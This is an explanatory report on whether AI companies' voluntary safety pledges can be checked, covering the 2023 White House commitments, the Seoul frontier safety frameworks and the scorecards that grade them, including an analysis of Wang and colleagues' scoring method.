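# Self-declared conformity with voluntary AI principles, and what checks it

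## What a self-declared AI safety claim says, and what could show it false

Self-declared conformity is a company's own statement, with no outside check behind it, that it meets a set of principles, a standard or a pledge. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) make many such statements, for example that they test their models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft, or will stop work on a model that proves too dangerous. Most of these are voluntary commitments, meaning public promises that no law required. How far anyone can rely on them depends on how the company worded them and on who can find out whether they are true.

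### Principles, pledges and frameworks

Lists of AI principles came first. Each company writes its own, in general terms such as safety, fairness or privacy. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) observed that such principles are not binding, that it is often unclear what actions they require, and that outsiders are poorly placed to judge whether a company follows them. By then, critics were already calling such lists "ethics washing".

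In a government-brokered pledge, officials agree on one text with several companies, and each company signs it. Two examples are the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. AGORA's copy of the Seoul text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists 16 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

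A frontier safety framework is more technical. Each developer writes its own, naming the dangerous capabilities it will test for, setting thresholds, and stating what it will do when a model crosses one. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. The Seoul signatories promised to publish such frameworks, and the UK government gave the next AI summit, in France in early 2025, as the deadline. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, counted twelve developers that had published one since Seoul. California and the European Union now attach legal duties to these frameworks, so they are no longer entirely voluntary.

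Companies have commercial reasons to make safety claims. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, mention businesses and government agencies that hesitate to adopt AI, insurers that need to price the risk, and investors. Companies also have a regulatory motive, because lawmakers have less reason to step in when a company appears to govern itself. The White House signatories said they would follow their commitments until regulation covered the same ground. But an empty claim can bring the same benefits, and a careless developer can make much the same claim as a careful one while spending less on precautions. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, warn that a public commitment can make a company appear to have taken significant action when it has changed nothing.

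### Who does the checking

Older industries have a settled vocabulary for checks of this kind. Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, publish it as standard 17000, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020). Conformity assessment means demonstrating that something fulfils specified requirements, and the vocabulary sorts it by who does the demonstrating:

- A first-party check is one that a provider carries out on itself or on its own product.
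- A second-party check comes from someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a buyer. ISO and IEC also place consumer groups and consumer-protection regulators here.
- A third-party check comes from someone who is independent of the provider and has no user interest.

Whether a check is first-party depends more on who controls the checker than on who employs them. An outside consultant who acts on a company's behalf and under its control is still carrying out a first-party check. Brundage and colleagues report that outside testers of AI systems who see non-public information usually work under private contracts, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of their findings. The more of that control a developer keeps, the closer the testing is to a first-party check, regardless of who signs the report.

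The vocabulary also distinguishes a declaration, which a first party issues after a check, from a certification, which a third party issues. ISO and IEC discourage the word "self-certification" because it blurs the two. Their standard 17050-1, *Conformity assessment* (2004), requires a declaration to be based on the results of an assessment. The declaration must identify the issuer and the product or process, list every requirement the issuer claims to meet, and include a date, a signature and any limits on its validity. The issuer must also have procedures for checking again when the product or the standard changes. An AI company doesn't have to meet any of these conditions when it announces that it honours a pledge.

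A checker needs access to the evidence as well as independence. A company checking itself has that access but lacks credibility, and the outside researchers who would be credible often can't see the evidence. Under the ISO/IEC definition, an academic who grades companies from their websites and an auditor who reads their test logs are both third parties, but the auditor can settle far more questions. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes the arrangement for AI laboratories' voluntary commitments as first-party throughout: the laboratories define safety, evaluate themselves against their own definition and interpret the results.

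### Five kinds of claim

In their 2020 paper, Brundage and colleagues called for "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements on which evidence and argument can bear. A claim is falsifiable if one can say in advance what observation would show it to be false. In practice, it also matters who could make that observation, and by when. A claim that only the chief executive could refute, and on no particular date, is falsifiable in principle but unlikely to be refuted in practice. Safety claims fall into five kinds, which differ greatly in how well they meet these tests.

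| Kind | Example | What would refute it | Who could see that | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | "We have published a framework" | No such document in public | Anyone | The promised date |
| Procedure | "We test every model before release" | One model that went out before its tests | Staff, or an auditor with the records | From each release |
| Measured performance | "98% accurate" | A fair repeat of the test with a clearly lower score | Anyone with the product and suitable test material | Once the product is on sale |
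| Conditional promise | "We will pause if a model reaches the threshold" | A model over the threshold and no pause | Often only the company, which runs the tests | No date until the condition occurs |
| Aspiration | "We put people first" | Nothing that both sides would accept | Nobody | Never |

Claims that something exists are the easiest to check if the thing is public. When the summit in France opened, anyone could look for the signatories' frameworks and see which were missing. A company may also claim to have something internal, such as a programme for catching staff who steal its models. Failing to find evidence of it on the company's website does not refute the claim because, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, a company can keep a pledge without publishing evidence of it. Public documents can also change. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced with altered text under the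 same web address or version label, so a careful claim of existence includes a version and a date.

A single counterexample can disprove a claim that a company follows a procedure in "every" case, but outsiders would struggle to find one because the company holds the test records. Qualifiers can also make a claim impossible to disprove. The Seoul signatories undertook to assess risks before deploying a model and, "as appropriate, before and during training". A company that deployed a model without any assessment would break this promise, but one that skipped the assessment during training could reply that none was appropriate. A promise about "release" also leaves a gap, because a developer may use a dangerous system only internally, which the promise does not cover.

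Independent testing can show a performance figure to be false. The US consumer-protection agency, the FTC, brought a complaint against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as "98 percent" accurate. In independent testing, the detector was 53 percent accurate on general-purpose text. As that case suggests, a percentage means little unless readers know what material was tested, on which version of the product, and when. AI systems change so often that, according to Brundage and colleagues, an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. If a developer reports the share of dangerous requests that its model refuses but doesn't share the list of requests, nobody else can repeat the measurement.

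Conditional promises are harder to check, because until the condition occurs, the company has neither kept its word nor broken it. ISO and IEC distinguish verification, which confirms the truth of a claim about past events or results, from validation, which confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. An outsider can ask today whether a promise to pause is plausible, for instance whether anyone at the company has the authority to order a pause, but can't verify that the company kept the promise until the condition occurs. In Seoul the companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. The same companies set the thresholds, with outside input, and judge whether a model has reached them.

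The text adds that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but that depends heavily on how the thresholds are worded. Google DeepMind once illustrated a threshold for research and development with a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress. Zhu records that a later version has only the phrase "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Two honest observers could now disagree about whether the same model had met the threshold.

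No observation could show an aspiration false. The 2020 paper by Brundage and colleagues gives an example: "Broadly, we will act in a way that aligns with society's interests". Engineers in aviation and nuclear power break a broad claim, such as "this plant is safe", into narrower ones and attach evidence and an argument to each. A company could do the same for an aspiration such as "we put people first". If it doesn't, outsiders who want to check must supply the narrower claims themselves, and the company can answer that it never promised those.

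### Making one pledge checkable

Take an invented company, Larkfield, which starts with this sentence:

> Larkfield puts safety at the heart of everything it builds.

No fact about Larkfield's conduct could contradict it. A critic who finds an untested model will hear that safety was at the heart of the decision not to test. Adding an actor, and with it an act, gives:

> Larkfield's safety team will test its models for the ability to help someone make a biological weapon.

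Staff can now say whether the team exists and whether it has ever run such a test, and a journalist knows whom to ask. The verb matters as much as the actor. Zhu ranks commitments on a ladder that runs from "must" and "will" through "aim to" down to "may", and "may test" would undo the improvement. Even with "will", though, a single round of tests in ten years would arguably satisfy the pledge. A date closes that gap:

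> From 1 March 2027, Larkfield's safety team will run this test on each new model at least 14 days before any customer can use it.

Anyone with the test log can now compare two dates. A test on 2 April and a launch on 10 April break the pledge. Larkfield could still find that a model is dangerous, launch it on schedule and have kept its word, because nothing yet follows from the result. So it adds a threshold:

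> Larkfield will not release a model that answers more than 20 of the test's 100 questions correctly.

A score of 27 followed by a launch is now a breach. This works only if Larkfield fixes the questions and the pass mark beforehand, just as an audit in the ISO/IEC sense requires someone to define the requirements before the audit starts. Up to this point, however, only insiders could catch the company out. The last addition is a place of publication:

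> On the day of release, Larkfield will post the score, the test date and the model's version number on its safety page.

Launching a model without posting a score breaks the pledge, and anyone with an internet connection can see it. To check whether a posted score is true, or whether the 100 questions are a good measure of danger, someone independent needs access to the model and the logs.

Larkfield could also rewrite the pledge. Zhu examined 392 material changes, such as changes to a commitment's scope, threshold, actor or strength, in revisions for which the developers had published some account of what was new. For 64% of the changes, a reader of that account could not tell which commitment had changed and in what direction, and for 30% the account gave no usable hint. A pledge therefore needs a public record of its earlier versions to stay checkable.

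Each of these additions gives Larkfield another way to fail in public. A rival that stops at the first sentence avoids that risk. It also faces less legal risk, because US law on deception concerns claims likely to mislead consumers about something that matters to their choices, and a regulator can do little about a slogan. This is probably one reason so many safety claims stay vague.

### Whether signing changed anything

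Suppose Larkfield keeps its pledge to the letter and posts every score. Its claim is true, and outsiders can see that the scores are posted. People often confuse these two points with a separate question, whether signing the pledge changed what the company does. If Larkfield had already tested its models this way for years, signing made no difference to its conduct. Conversely, a company that used to test nothing might promise to test every model and then test eight in ten. It would have broken its pledge but changed its behaviour a great deal.

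Scholars of international law call these two things compliance and effectiveness. The essay *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* uses the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases as its example. A state complied if it had made the emission cuts it accepted by the end of 2012, whereas effectiveness concerns whether the treaty influenced what the state did. A country whose emissions fell far enough because factories had closed for unrelated reasons would have complied without trying.

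Measuring a pledge's effect means comparing what the company did with what it would have done anyway, which nobody can observe. The estimate therefore depends on what is used as a substitute. In an invented example, signatories tested 60% of their models before a pledge and 90% after it, while companies that did not sign went from 30% to 55%. Comparing the two groups after the pledge gives an effect of 35 percentage points, and comparing the signatories with their own past gives 30. But the non-signatories also improved by 25 points, perhaps because customers had begun to ask for tests. If the signatories would have improved by as much without the pledge, its effect was (90 − 60) − (55 − 30) = 5 points.

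It is hard to know what a company would have done without a pledge. Companies choose whether to sign, and those that already meet most of a pledge's terms have the least to change when they do. Wang and colleagues suspected something like this with the White House commitments, where the earliest signatories scored better than later ones and may simply have had business practices that fitted the text. Frontier AI has almost no comparison group, since every major developer now publishes a safety framework, and records of earlier practice are scarce. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories report after six months on what they did for each commitment, partly to show whether they departed from what they would otherwise have done.

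Comparing successive versions of a company's public documents cannot replace such a record. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer may tighten its internal procedures while simplifying the published text, or do the reverse.

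## The 2023 White House commitments, scored from public documents

AI companies signed the Biden White House's voluntary commitments in three rounds. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024, after launching Apple Intelligence. All 16 accepted essentially the same eight commitments, which the White House set out in a three-page document.

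The administration promised to "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities", but it did not set up a way to monitor them and set no penalty for breaking the commitments. Only one of the eight commitments required the companies to publish anything. President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but the commitments stayed in place.

The commitments had no official monitor. The most detailed check was a scorecard by Wang and three colleagues at Brown, Harvard and Stanford, who graded 16 companies against a fixed list of indicators. The table shows the number of indicators for each of the eight commitments and the average score across the companies.

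| Commitment | What the companies promised | Indicators | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | To have staff and outside experts attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour | 3 | 35% |
| Information sharing | To tell other companies and governments about risks and about attempts to get round safeguards | 4 | 50% |
| Model-weight security | To protect unreleased weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, from theft | 3 | 17% |
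| Third-party reporting | To reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses | 2 | 34% |
| Watermarking and provenance | To help people recognise AI-generated sound and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | To publish what models can do, their limits and the results of safety tests | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | To study harms such as bias, and to protect privacy and children | 4 | 55% |
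| Society's greatest challenges | To apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer, and to educate the public | 3 | 35% |

The commitments signed in July applied only to generative models more powerful overall than any then on the market, and the text named GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of those existing models. In September, the White House changed the threshold to the signatory's own most advanced model. A July signatory that later released only modest models could argue that the commitments had never applied to those models.

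### From three pages to 480 decisions

The White House text gives no test for whether a company has done enough. Wang and colleagues took 30 verbatim excerpts from it and turned each into a yes/no question. Four of the questions come from one sentence in the seventh commitment, in which companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams" and to advancing safety research, advancing privacy and protecting children.

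Many of the excerpts were too vague to score directly, so the researchers wrote criteria for each one. For example, to earn the point for empowering trust and safety teams, a company had to name such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

The researchers scored 16 companies on 30 indicators, making 480 decisions in all. A company scored 1 if its own public documents showed that it had met the indicator, and 0 otherwise. The researchers stopped collecting evidence on 31 December 2024. They left out leaks, journalism and outside analysis so that each company controlled its own score through what it chose to publish. They first gathered technical reports, policies and blog posts by hand, then used the AI search service Perplexity to look for more on each company and indicator.

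Two authors independently scored all 480 pairs, each giving a source and a quotation for every score. They agreed on 363 pairs, or 75.6%. All four authors then discussed the other 117 until they settled on a score for each. They attribute much of the disagreement to the wording of the commitments and to uncertainty about how it applied to each company.

The researchers call this 75.6% agreement substantial, which is generous, because two people answering yes/no questions will often agree by chance. If each scorer said yes about half the time, as the final scores suggest, they would agree by chance on about 50% of the pairs. Agreement beyond chance is then (75.6 − 50) / (100 − 50), or about half of what was possible. The researchers also refined their criteria as disagreements arose, so they settled the rules after seeing some of the evidence. But they published every score with its reason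 and source, so readers can check any decision.

### The scores

OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), and Apple came last with four (13%). In the full paper's score table, the companies meet a combined 251 of the 480, an average of 52%. The abstract page for Wang and colleagues' paper in the conference proceedings also gives 52%, but the conference paper itself gives 54% in its abstract and 53.3% in its results.

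These discrepancies are small, but they affect the order at the top. The text of the full paper gives Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI 83% each, while its table adds up to 80% for Anthropic and 73% for Microsoft, the figures that the conference paper uses. With 117 disputed decisions, a gap of one or two indicators means little, but the gap of 21 indicators between OpenAI and Apple is much harder to attribute to those disputes.

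The average also depends on the weighting. Each indicator counts equally, so public reporting, which has seven indicators, counts three and a half times as much as third-party reporting, which has two. Weighting the eight commitments equally instead lowers the overall average to 48%.

Model-weight security, the lowest-scoring commitment, shows how the individual decisions add up. Its three indicators ask whether a company has cybersecurity measures specific to its weights, a programme for detecting insider threats, and a rule that only staff who need the weights can reach them. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI met two each, and Amazon and Google met one each. Across 16 companies, the average is therefore:

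(3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (16 × 3) = 8 / 48 = 16.7%

The other 11 companies, including Palantir, scored zero in the summary table. On Palantir's detailed score sheet, however, the researchers awarded all three points by default because, as far as they knew, it did not develop frontier models. Counting those points raises the average to 11/48, or 22.9%, and reduces the number of zeros to ten. The conference paper reports an average of 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results, but 11 zeros in both.

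All 16 companies earned the point for reporting what their models can do, which they have a commercial reason to publish anyway. They also earned the point for joining a forum on safety standards, because they all belonged to a consortium that the US government had set up. None earned the point for helping citizens understand AI.

Only Anthropic and OpenAI documented red-teaming for every risk the commitments list, including a model's ability to copy itself. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies, had already noticed that gap at Microsoft and Meta, according to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first signing. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, which could be a precursor to self-replication.

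### What a zero means

A zero means that the researchers didn't find enough public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, which doesn't prove that the company broke it. Salesforce scored zero for internal red-teaming, although it said it had run 19 exercises, because it published nothing showing that they covered misuse, societal risks and national security. Microsoft published safety evaluations of its Phi-4 model but scored zero for reporting them, because none dealt with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

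Wang and colleagues accept that security or confidentiality can justify a company not disclosing information. They defend their rule on the grounds that the companies made these commitments publicly and have spoken in favour of transparency. They also argue that most companies could disclose more without harming their security or profits.

That defence works better for some indicators than for others. Under the public reporting commitment, companies promised to publish, so a missing document comes close to a breach if the search was thorough and the model was in scope. A bounty programme is of little use unless outside researchers know about it, so a company's silence about one is strong evidence that it doesn't exist. The defence is stronger for security, where a company may not want thieves to know how it guards its models.

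A company that doesn't publicly mention a practice scores zero for it, but the chance that it has the practice depends partly on how often companies publicise it. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 of 100 companies have an insider-threat programme and one in ten of those mentions it publicly. That leaves 72 silent companies with a programme and 20 without one, so a silent company has a 78% chance of having one. Now suppose that 80 of 100 run a bounty and 95% of those advertise it. Only four run one silently, alongside the 20 that have none, so the chance falls to 17%.

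The researchers can fairly reply that companies could disclose more about security without giving thieves much help. Anthropic earned its point for insider threats because its public safety framework indicated that a programme existed, and other companies could have disclosed as much. But this means the score for this indicator mostly reflects whether a company mentioned such a programme, and outsiders can't tell from it how well any company protects its model weights.

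The scoring for third-party reporting is stricter than the promise. The companies promised to set up bounties, contests or prizes "or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs", but the researchers scored each option as a separate indicator. Google and Meta had extended existing programmes to cover AI, so each received only half marks. Counting either option as enough raises the average for this commitment from 34% to 50%, since eight of the 16 companies had met at least one.

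A score of 1 also needs careful interpretation, because the researchers gave credit for a constructive step even when a company's other conduct worked against the commitment. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers question whether such broad commitments have any meaning.

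OpenAI earned both points for bounties, including one for covering problems with its models. In the Transformer article, Stein-Perlman had said that OpenAI's programme excluded such problems. OpenAI could have changed the programme in the months between, but the researchers cite OpenAI's 2023 announcement as their source for that point. More broadly, Stein-Perlman thought that most companies technically met most of the commitments but often carried them out weakly. He said the wording on bounties was so loose that a programme excluding many problems with models arguably complied.

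Company documents also cannot show whether a company did its testing well. OpenAI received full marks for red-teaming, largely because of the published safety report for its o1 model. An OpenAI whistleblower had told the Washington Post that the company rushed through its internal tests of an earlier model, GPT-4o, in a week. The scoring rules excluded such evidence for all models.

### Sixteen different businesses

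The companies made the same commitments, though they do quite different work. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell cloud computing as well as their own models, while Nvidia mainly sells chips. Scale AI tests other developers' models, but it received no credit for this under internal red-teaming because it described no such tests of its own systems.

When a commitment did not apply to a company, the researchers usually awarded the points by default. Eight companies had no flagship model that produced sound or images, and each received all four points for watermarking. Those 32 points are 13% of all points earned. Excluding them from both the points earned and the points possible lowers the overall average from 52% to 49%, and Inflection's score from 37% to 27%.

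Apple had an image generator and had said it intended to label the images, but it had not shown that it did so. It scored zero on all four indicators. If it had offered no image generator, the same rule would have raised its score from four points to eight.

The researchers applied the model-specific indicators to one flagship model per company, so a different choice of flagship could have changed several scores. For Microsoft they chose Phi-4, which Microsoft built itself, although the company also sells access to OpenAI's models. Microsoft still received a watermarking point for a tool that checks images from OpenAI's DALL-E.

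Wang and colleagues recognise the mismatch and recommend that governments tailor commitments to each company or to its role in the supply chain. They cite a 2024 White House pledge against using AI to make sexual images of people without their consent, in which Meta and Microsoft took on different obligations to match the platforms they run.

### Whether signing made a difference

The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 42.5%. Six of the companies, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, were members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, at the time. They averaged 74%, and the other ten averaged 39%.

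These are nearly the same comparison, since all six members were also July signatories. The seventh July signatory, Inflection, was not a member, and its 37% is below the September average. One company's score isn't conclusive, but it doesn't support the idea that signing early raised the others' scores. Size, money and a business centred on frontier models could all explain the pattern. Membership also earned points directly, because the researchers accepted it as evidence for two of the information-sharing indicators. That accounts for at most 7 of the 35 percentage points between the two groups.

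The study cannot separate these explanations because it has neither a record of earlier practice nor a comparison group. The AI developers xAI and Mistral AI, which did not sign, might have served as a rough comparison, but the researchers scored only signatories.

Some of the conduct that earned points predates the commitments. Salesforce's point for protecting children rests on a task force against child abuse material that dates from 2019, and Meta earned points for climate research and AI education based on pages from 2022. These practices may well satisfy the text of the commitments, but signing can't have caused them. The researchers' standard Perplexity query also asked for anything a company had done since the beginning of 2023, more than six months before the first companies signed and about a year and a half before Apple did.

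### When companies report on themselves

Eight signatories published accounts of how they were meeting the commitments, and Wang and colleagues sometimes disagreed with them. Meta said it had fulfilled the promise to share information by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limits. The researchers counted that as public reporting instead, because their criteria for information sharing required something beyond what was already public. Salesforce took credit for a bounty programme without specifying that it covered the company's own AI systems.

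On 18 December 2024, the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, began emailing signatories of the White House commitments and of a second pledge, the AI Election Accord, to ask for such accounts directly. It asked each company to go through its commitments by number and describe specific actions. Google and about 20 other technology companies had announced the accord at the Munich Security Conference in February 2024 to set expectations for how they would handle deceptive AI content about elections. The published correspondence, which includes the reply from Amazon (2025), shows how differently the companies responded.

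ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, answered within hours and referred the Brennan Center to the company's October update on election preparations. Arm, a chip designer, wrote that it had made "continued progress" on technology for tracing where digital content comes from and that it remained committed to its partners. Amazon, which had signed both pledges, replied 12 days after the deadline. It described its approach to responsible AI, its testing and the invisible watermarks in its image and video models, but did not go through the commitments by number or mention elections. Neither Arm nor Amazon said how much deceptive election content it had found or removed.

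Google's answer was more useful. It referred to an existing progress report for the Munich accord, but went through the White House commitments one at a time. Outsiders could test some of its statements, for instance that its Gemini chatbot answered only certain kinds of election questions and that advertisers had to disclose digitally altered material in election advertisements. Other statements were weak evidence. Under information sharing, Google cited its signing of the Seoul commitments, which was only another promise. Under model-weight security, it said that it stored its models on infrastructure where "we can apply" its security framework, which doesn't establish that it applies the framework.

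The Brennan Center told the companies that it would judge fulfilment from their replies and from earlier written statements, such as their answers to a letter from Senator Mark Warner in May 2024. It had found no answer from the security company Gen. The reviewer was independent, but its evidence came from the companies under review. This kind of review can expose vague or missing answers but cannot detect a specific answer that is false.

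The G7 governments published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023 through their Hiroshima Process. Its 11 commitments include risk management, data protection and transparency reporting. Companies never signed the code the way they signed the White House text. In February 2025, the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, launched a reporting framework for the code. Organisations that choose to take part answer a common questionnaire about their practices, and the OECD publishes the answers. It published the first ones that April.

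A common questionnaire makes evasion easier to spot than it was in the Brennan Center's correspondence, because evasive answers appear next to direct ones. It also comes close to the standard public report that Wang and colleagues recommend. But the organisations are still describing their own conduct, and publishing their answers side by side doesn't verify them. The same limits apply to a web page where Anthropic lists its commitments, including those under the White House, G7 and Seoul texts, next to the actions it has taken on each. Wang and colleagues cite the page as good practice, but point out that it shows how Anthropic matches its actions to its promises, not whether those actions are enough.

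## Scorecards of frontier safety frameworks

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework by the February 2025 summit in France was easy to check, unlike most of the White House commitments. Several groups have since graded the companies' frameworks.

The Seoul text, which AGORA reproduces, also prescribes much of a framework's content. A signatory has to set thresholds, explain how it chose them, give examples of situations that would cross them, and say what it will do if a model exceeds them. It also has to explain what part, if any, outsiders play in judging whether it keeps to its framework. Companies may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", and the text names nobody else to judge whether a detail qualifies.

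### Who published

Four more companies later joined the original 16. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps a public list of the companies' frameworks, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In December 2025, the list included frameworks from 12 of the 20 companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The other six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai).

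The number of frameworks has not changed since just after the deadline. METR (2025) counted 12 in March 2025, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, gave the same total in 2026. Mistral and Z.ai still had no framework in June 2026, two years after signing.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had detailed policies before they signed the pledge, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), so at least three of the 12 frameworks did not result from it. Of the other 17 signatories, nine later published a framework and eight did not. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which never signed, have not published one either. This could be because they did not sign or because they are Chinese companies, since none of the three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu) has published a framework.

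### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes a scorecard of AI companies about twice a year. The latest edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), came out in July 2026. It covers nine companies, most of which the institute chose because their models ranked near the top of a public leaderboard. It has 37 indicators in six domains:

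- Risk Assessment (6 indicators): the tests for dangerous abilities that a company has run on its main model.
- Current Harms (9): benchmark results, safety incidents, privacy and military use.
- Safety Frameworks (4): the content of the published framework.
- Existential Safety (4): plans and research for keeping control of AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.
- Governance and Accountability (4): legal structure and the treatment of whistleblowers.
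- Information Sharing (10): published documents, voluntary pledges and positions on new laws.

The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, benchmarks and news reports. They also emailed each company 35 questions on matters that companies rarely disclose, such as how independent their outside testers are. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, although xAI had answered for the previous edition.

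Seven outside experts in AI and its governance then read the evidence and graded each company in each domain they reviewed. They shared a description of what an A, B, C, D or F meant, but each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute keeps their individual grades confidential. It converts the letters into numbers (4.0 for an A, 3.0 for a B and so on, with a plus or minus adding or subtracting about 0.3), averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, and then averages the six domains. Safety Frameworks, with four indicators, therefore counts as much as Information Sharing, with ten.

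### The grades of summer 2026

| Company | Score | Overall, Summer 2026 | Overall, Winter 2025 | Safety Frameworks, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | C- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F |
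| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded | F |

The letter grades fit the numerical scores only if each score is rounded down to the next letter. Anthropic has a C+ (2.3), although its score of 2.66 is much closer to a B- (2.7). Rounding to the nearest letter would give it a B- and raise xAI and DeepSeek from F to D-. OpenAI is only 0.02 short of a C+, and the institute gives it a C in the table but a C+ in the accompanying text.

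Of the eight companies in both editions, only Meta's grade rose. The grades of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell, and the other three did not change. The institute had also added a reviewer to the panel and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, to Current Harms, which may account for part of the change in grades.

The reviewers found Anthropic's framework the most detailed. It makes an officer responsible for carrying it out and provides for outside reviews. OpenAI's leaders can override the company's Safety Advisory Group. The reviewers could not tell who has the final say on safety at Google DeepMind, and they found no provision for an audit there. Meta's board has no power over decisions to deploy a model, and xAI's framework doesn't specify who decides. Few of the frameworks' thresholds are numerical. The reviewers also marked down the leading companies for weakening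 their pledges to pause development.

The weakest domain was Existential Safety. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, a D+, Google DeepMind got a D and the other six companies failed. (The institute's written summary puts the ceiling at C-, but its table has nothing above D+.)

### Grading only the text

SaferAI, a French non-profit, grades only the frameworks themselves. Its fullest assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling and five colleagues, covers all 12 frameworks. SaferAI's public ratings of July 2025, reported in Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), were an earlier round of the same exercise and also used 65 criteria, so the two aren't independent opinions.

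The criteria adapt risk management practices from aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries to AI. They fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. A framework scores 0% on a criterion if it does not mention the subject and 100% if it covers it to the highest possible standard. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than tentative wording such as "we may consider". One criterion is whether the framework provides for a senior executive in charge of risk. Anthropic scored 75% on it. Cohere, G42 and Microsoft scored 25% for mentioning a related role, and the other eight companies scored zero.

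Anthropic had the highest overall score at 34%, followed by OpenAI (33%), G42 (24%), Meta (21%) and Google DeepMind (20%). Amazon and Microsoft scored 18%, Nvidia and xAI 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. No company reached 25% for stating how much risk it would accept, and none committed to a process for discovering new kinds of risk.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median of 18%, if it copied the best provision that any of the 12 had written for each criterion. Companies could improve most in governance by borrowing from one another, since copying the best provisions there would score 75%, against a median of 20%. For risk analysis, it would score only 39%, which suggests that nobody in the industry has yet written good provisions for it.

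### Meta and Google DeepMind compared

Meta appears in both of these gradings and in a third by Zach Stein-Perlman, whose website AI Lab Watch scored seven companies. Meta's results look consistent when compared with Google DeepMind's, though they look contradictory on their own.

| Grading | What it covers | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index, overall | Documents, survey answers, benchmarks, incidents | 1.32 (D+) | 2.01 (C) |
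| AI Safety Index, Safety Frameworks | Mainly the framework | C- | C |
| Stelling and colleagues | The framework only | 21% | 20% |
| AI Lab Watch | Safety practices more broadly | 5% | 20% |

Only Stelling and colleagues put Meta ahead, crediting its framework with concrete threat scenarios. In one, an AI system breaks into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish without human help. Meta scored 41% for this kind of risk modelling, the highest of the 12. Google DeepMind lost marks for phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

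The lead is tiny, however. Averaging each company's scores for the four groups of criteria gives:

Meta: (23 + 27 + 20 + 15) / 4 = 21.25%

Google DeepMind: (22 + 21 + 27 + 12) / 4 = 20.5%

If risk treatment, the third figure, counted double, Google DeepMind would lead by 21.8% to 21.0%.

The Index's reviewers also praised Meta's threat modelling but thought its framework handled chemical and biological risks poorly. They credited Google DeepMind for tying its security measures to levels defined by the research organisation RAND. They also read newer documents, since both companies had revised their frameworks in April 2026. The two groups of graders largely agree on Meta's strengths but give them different weight.

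Meta falls further behind Google DeepMind when graders look beyond the framework. Stein-Perlman (2025) gave Meta 0% for sharing information about risks and 0% for planning for dangerous capabilities, while Google DeepMind got 13% and 26%. In the Index, Meta has a D- for Current Harms and an F for Existential Safety, while Google DeepMind has a C and a D.

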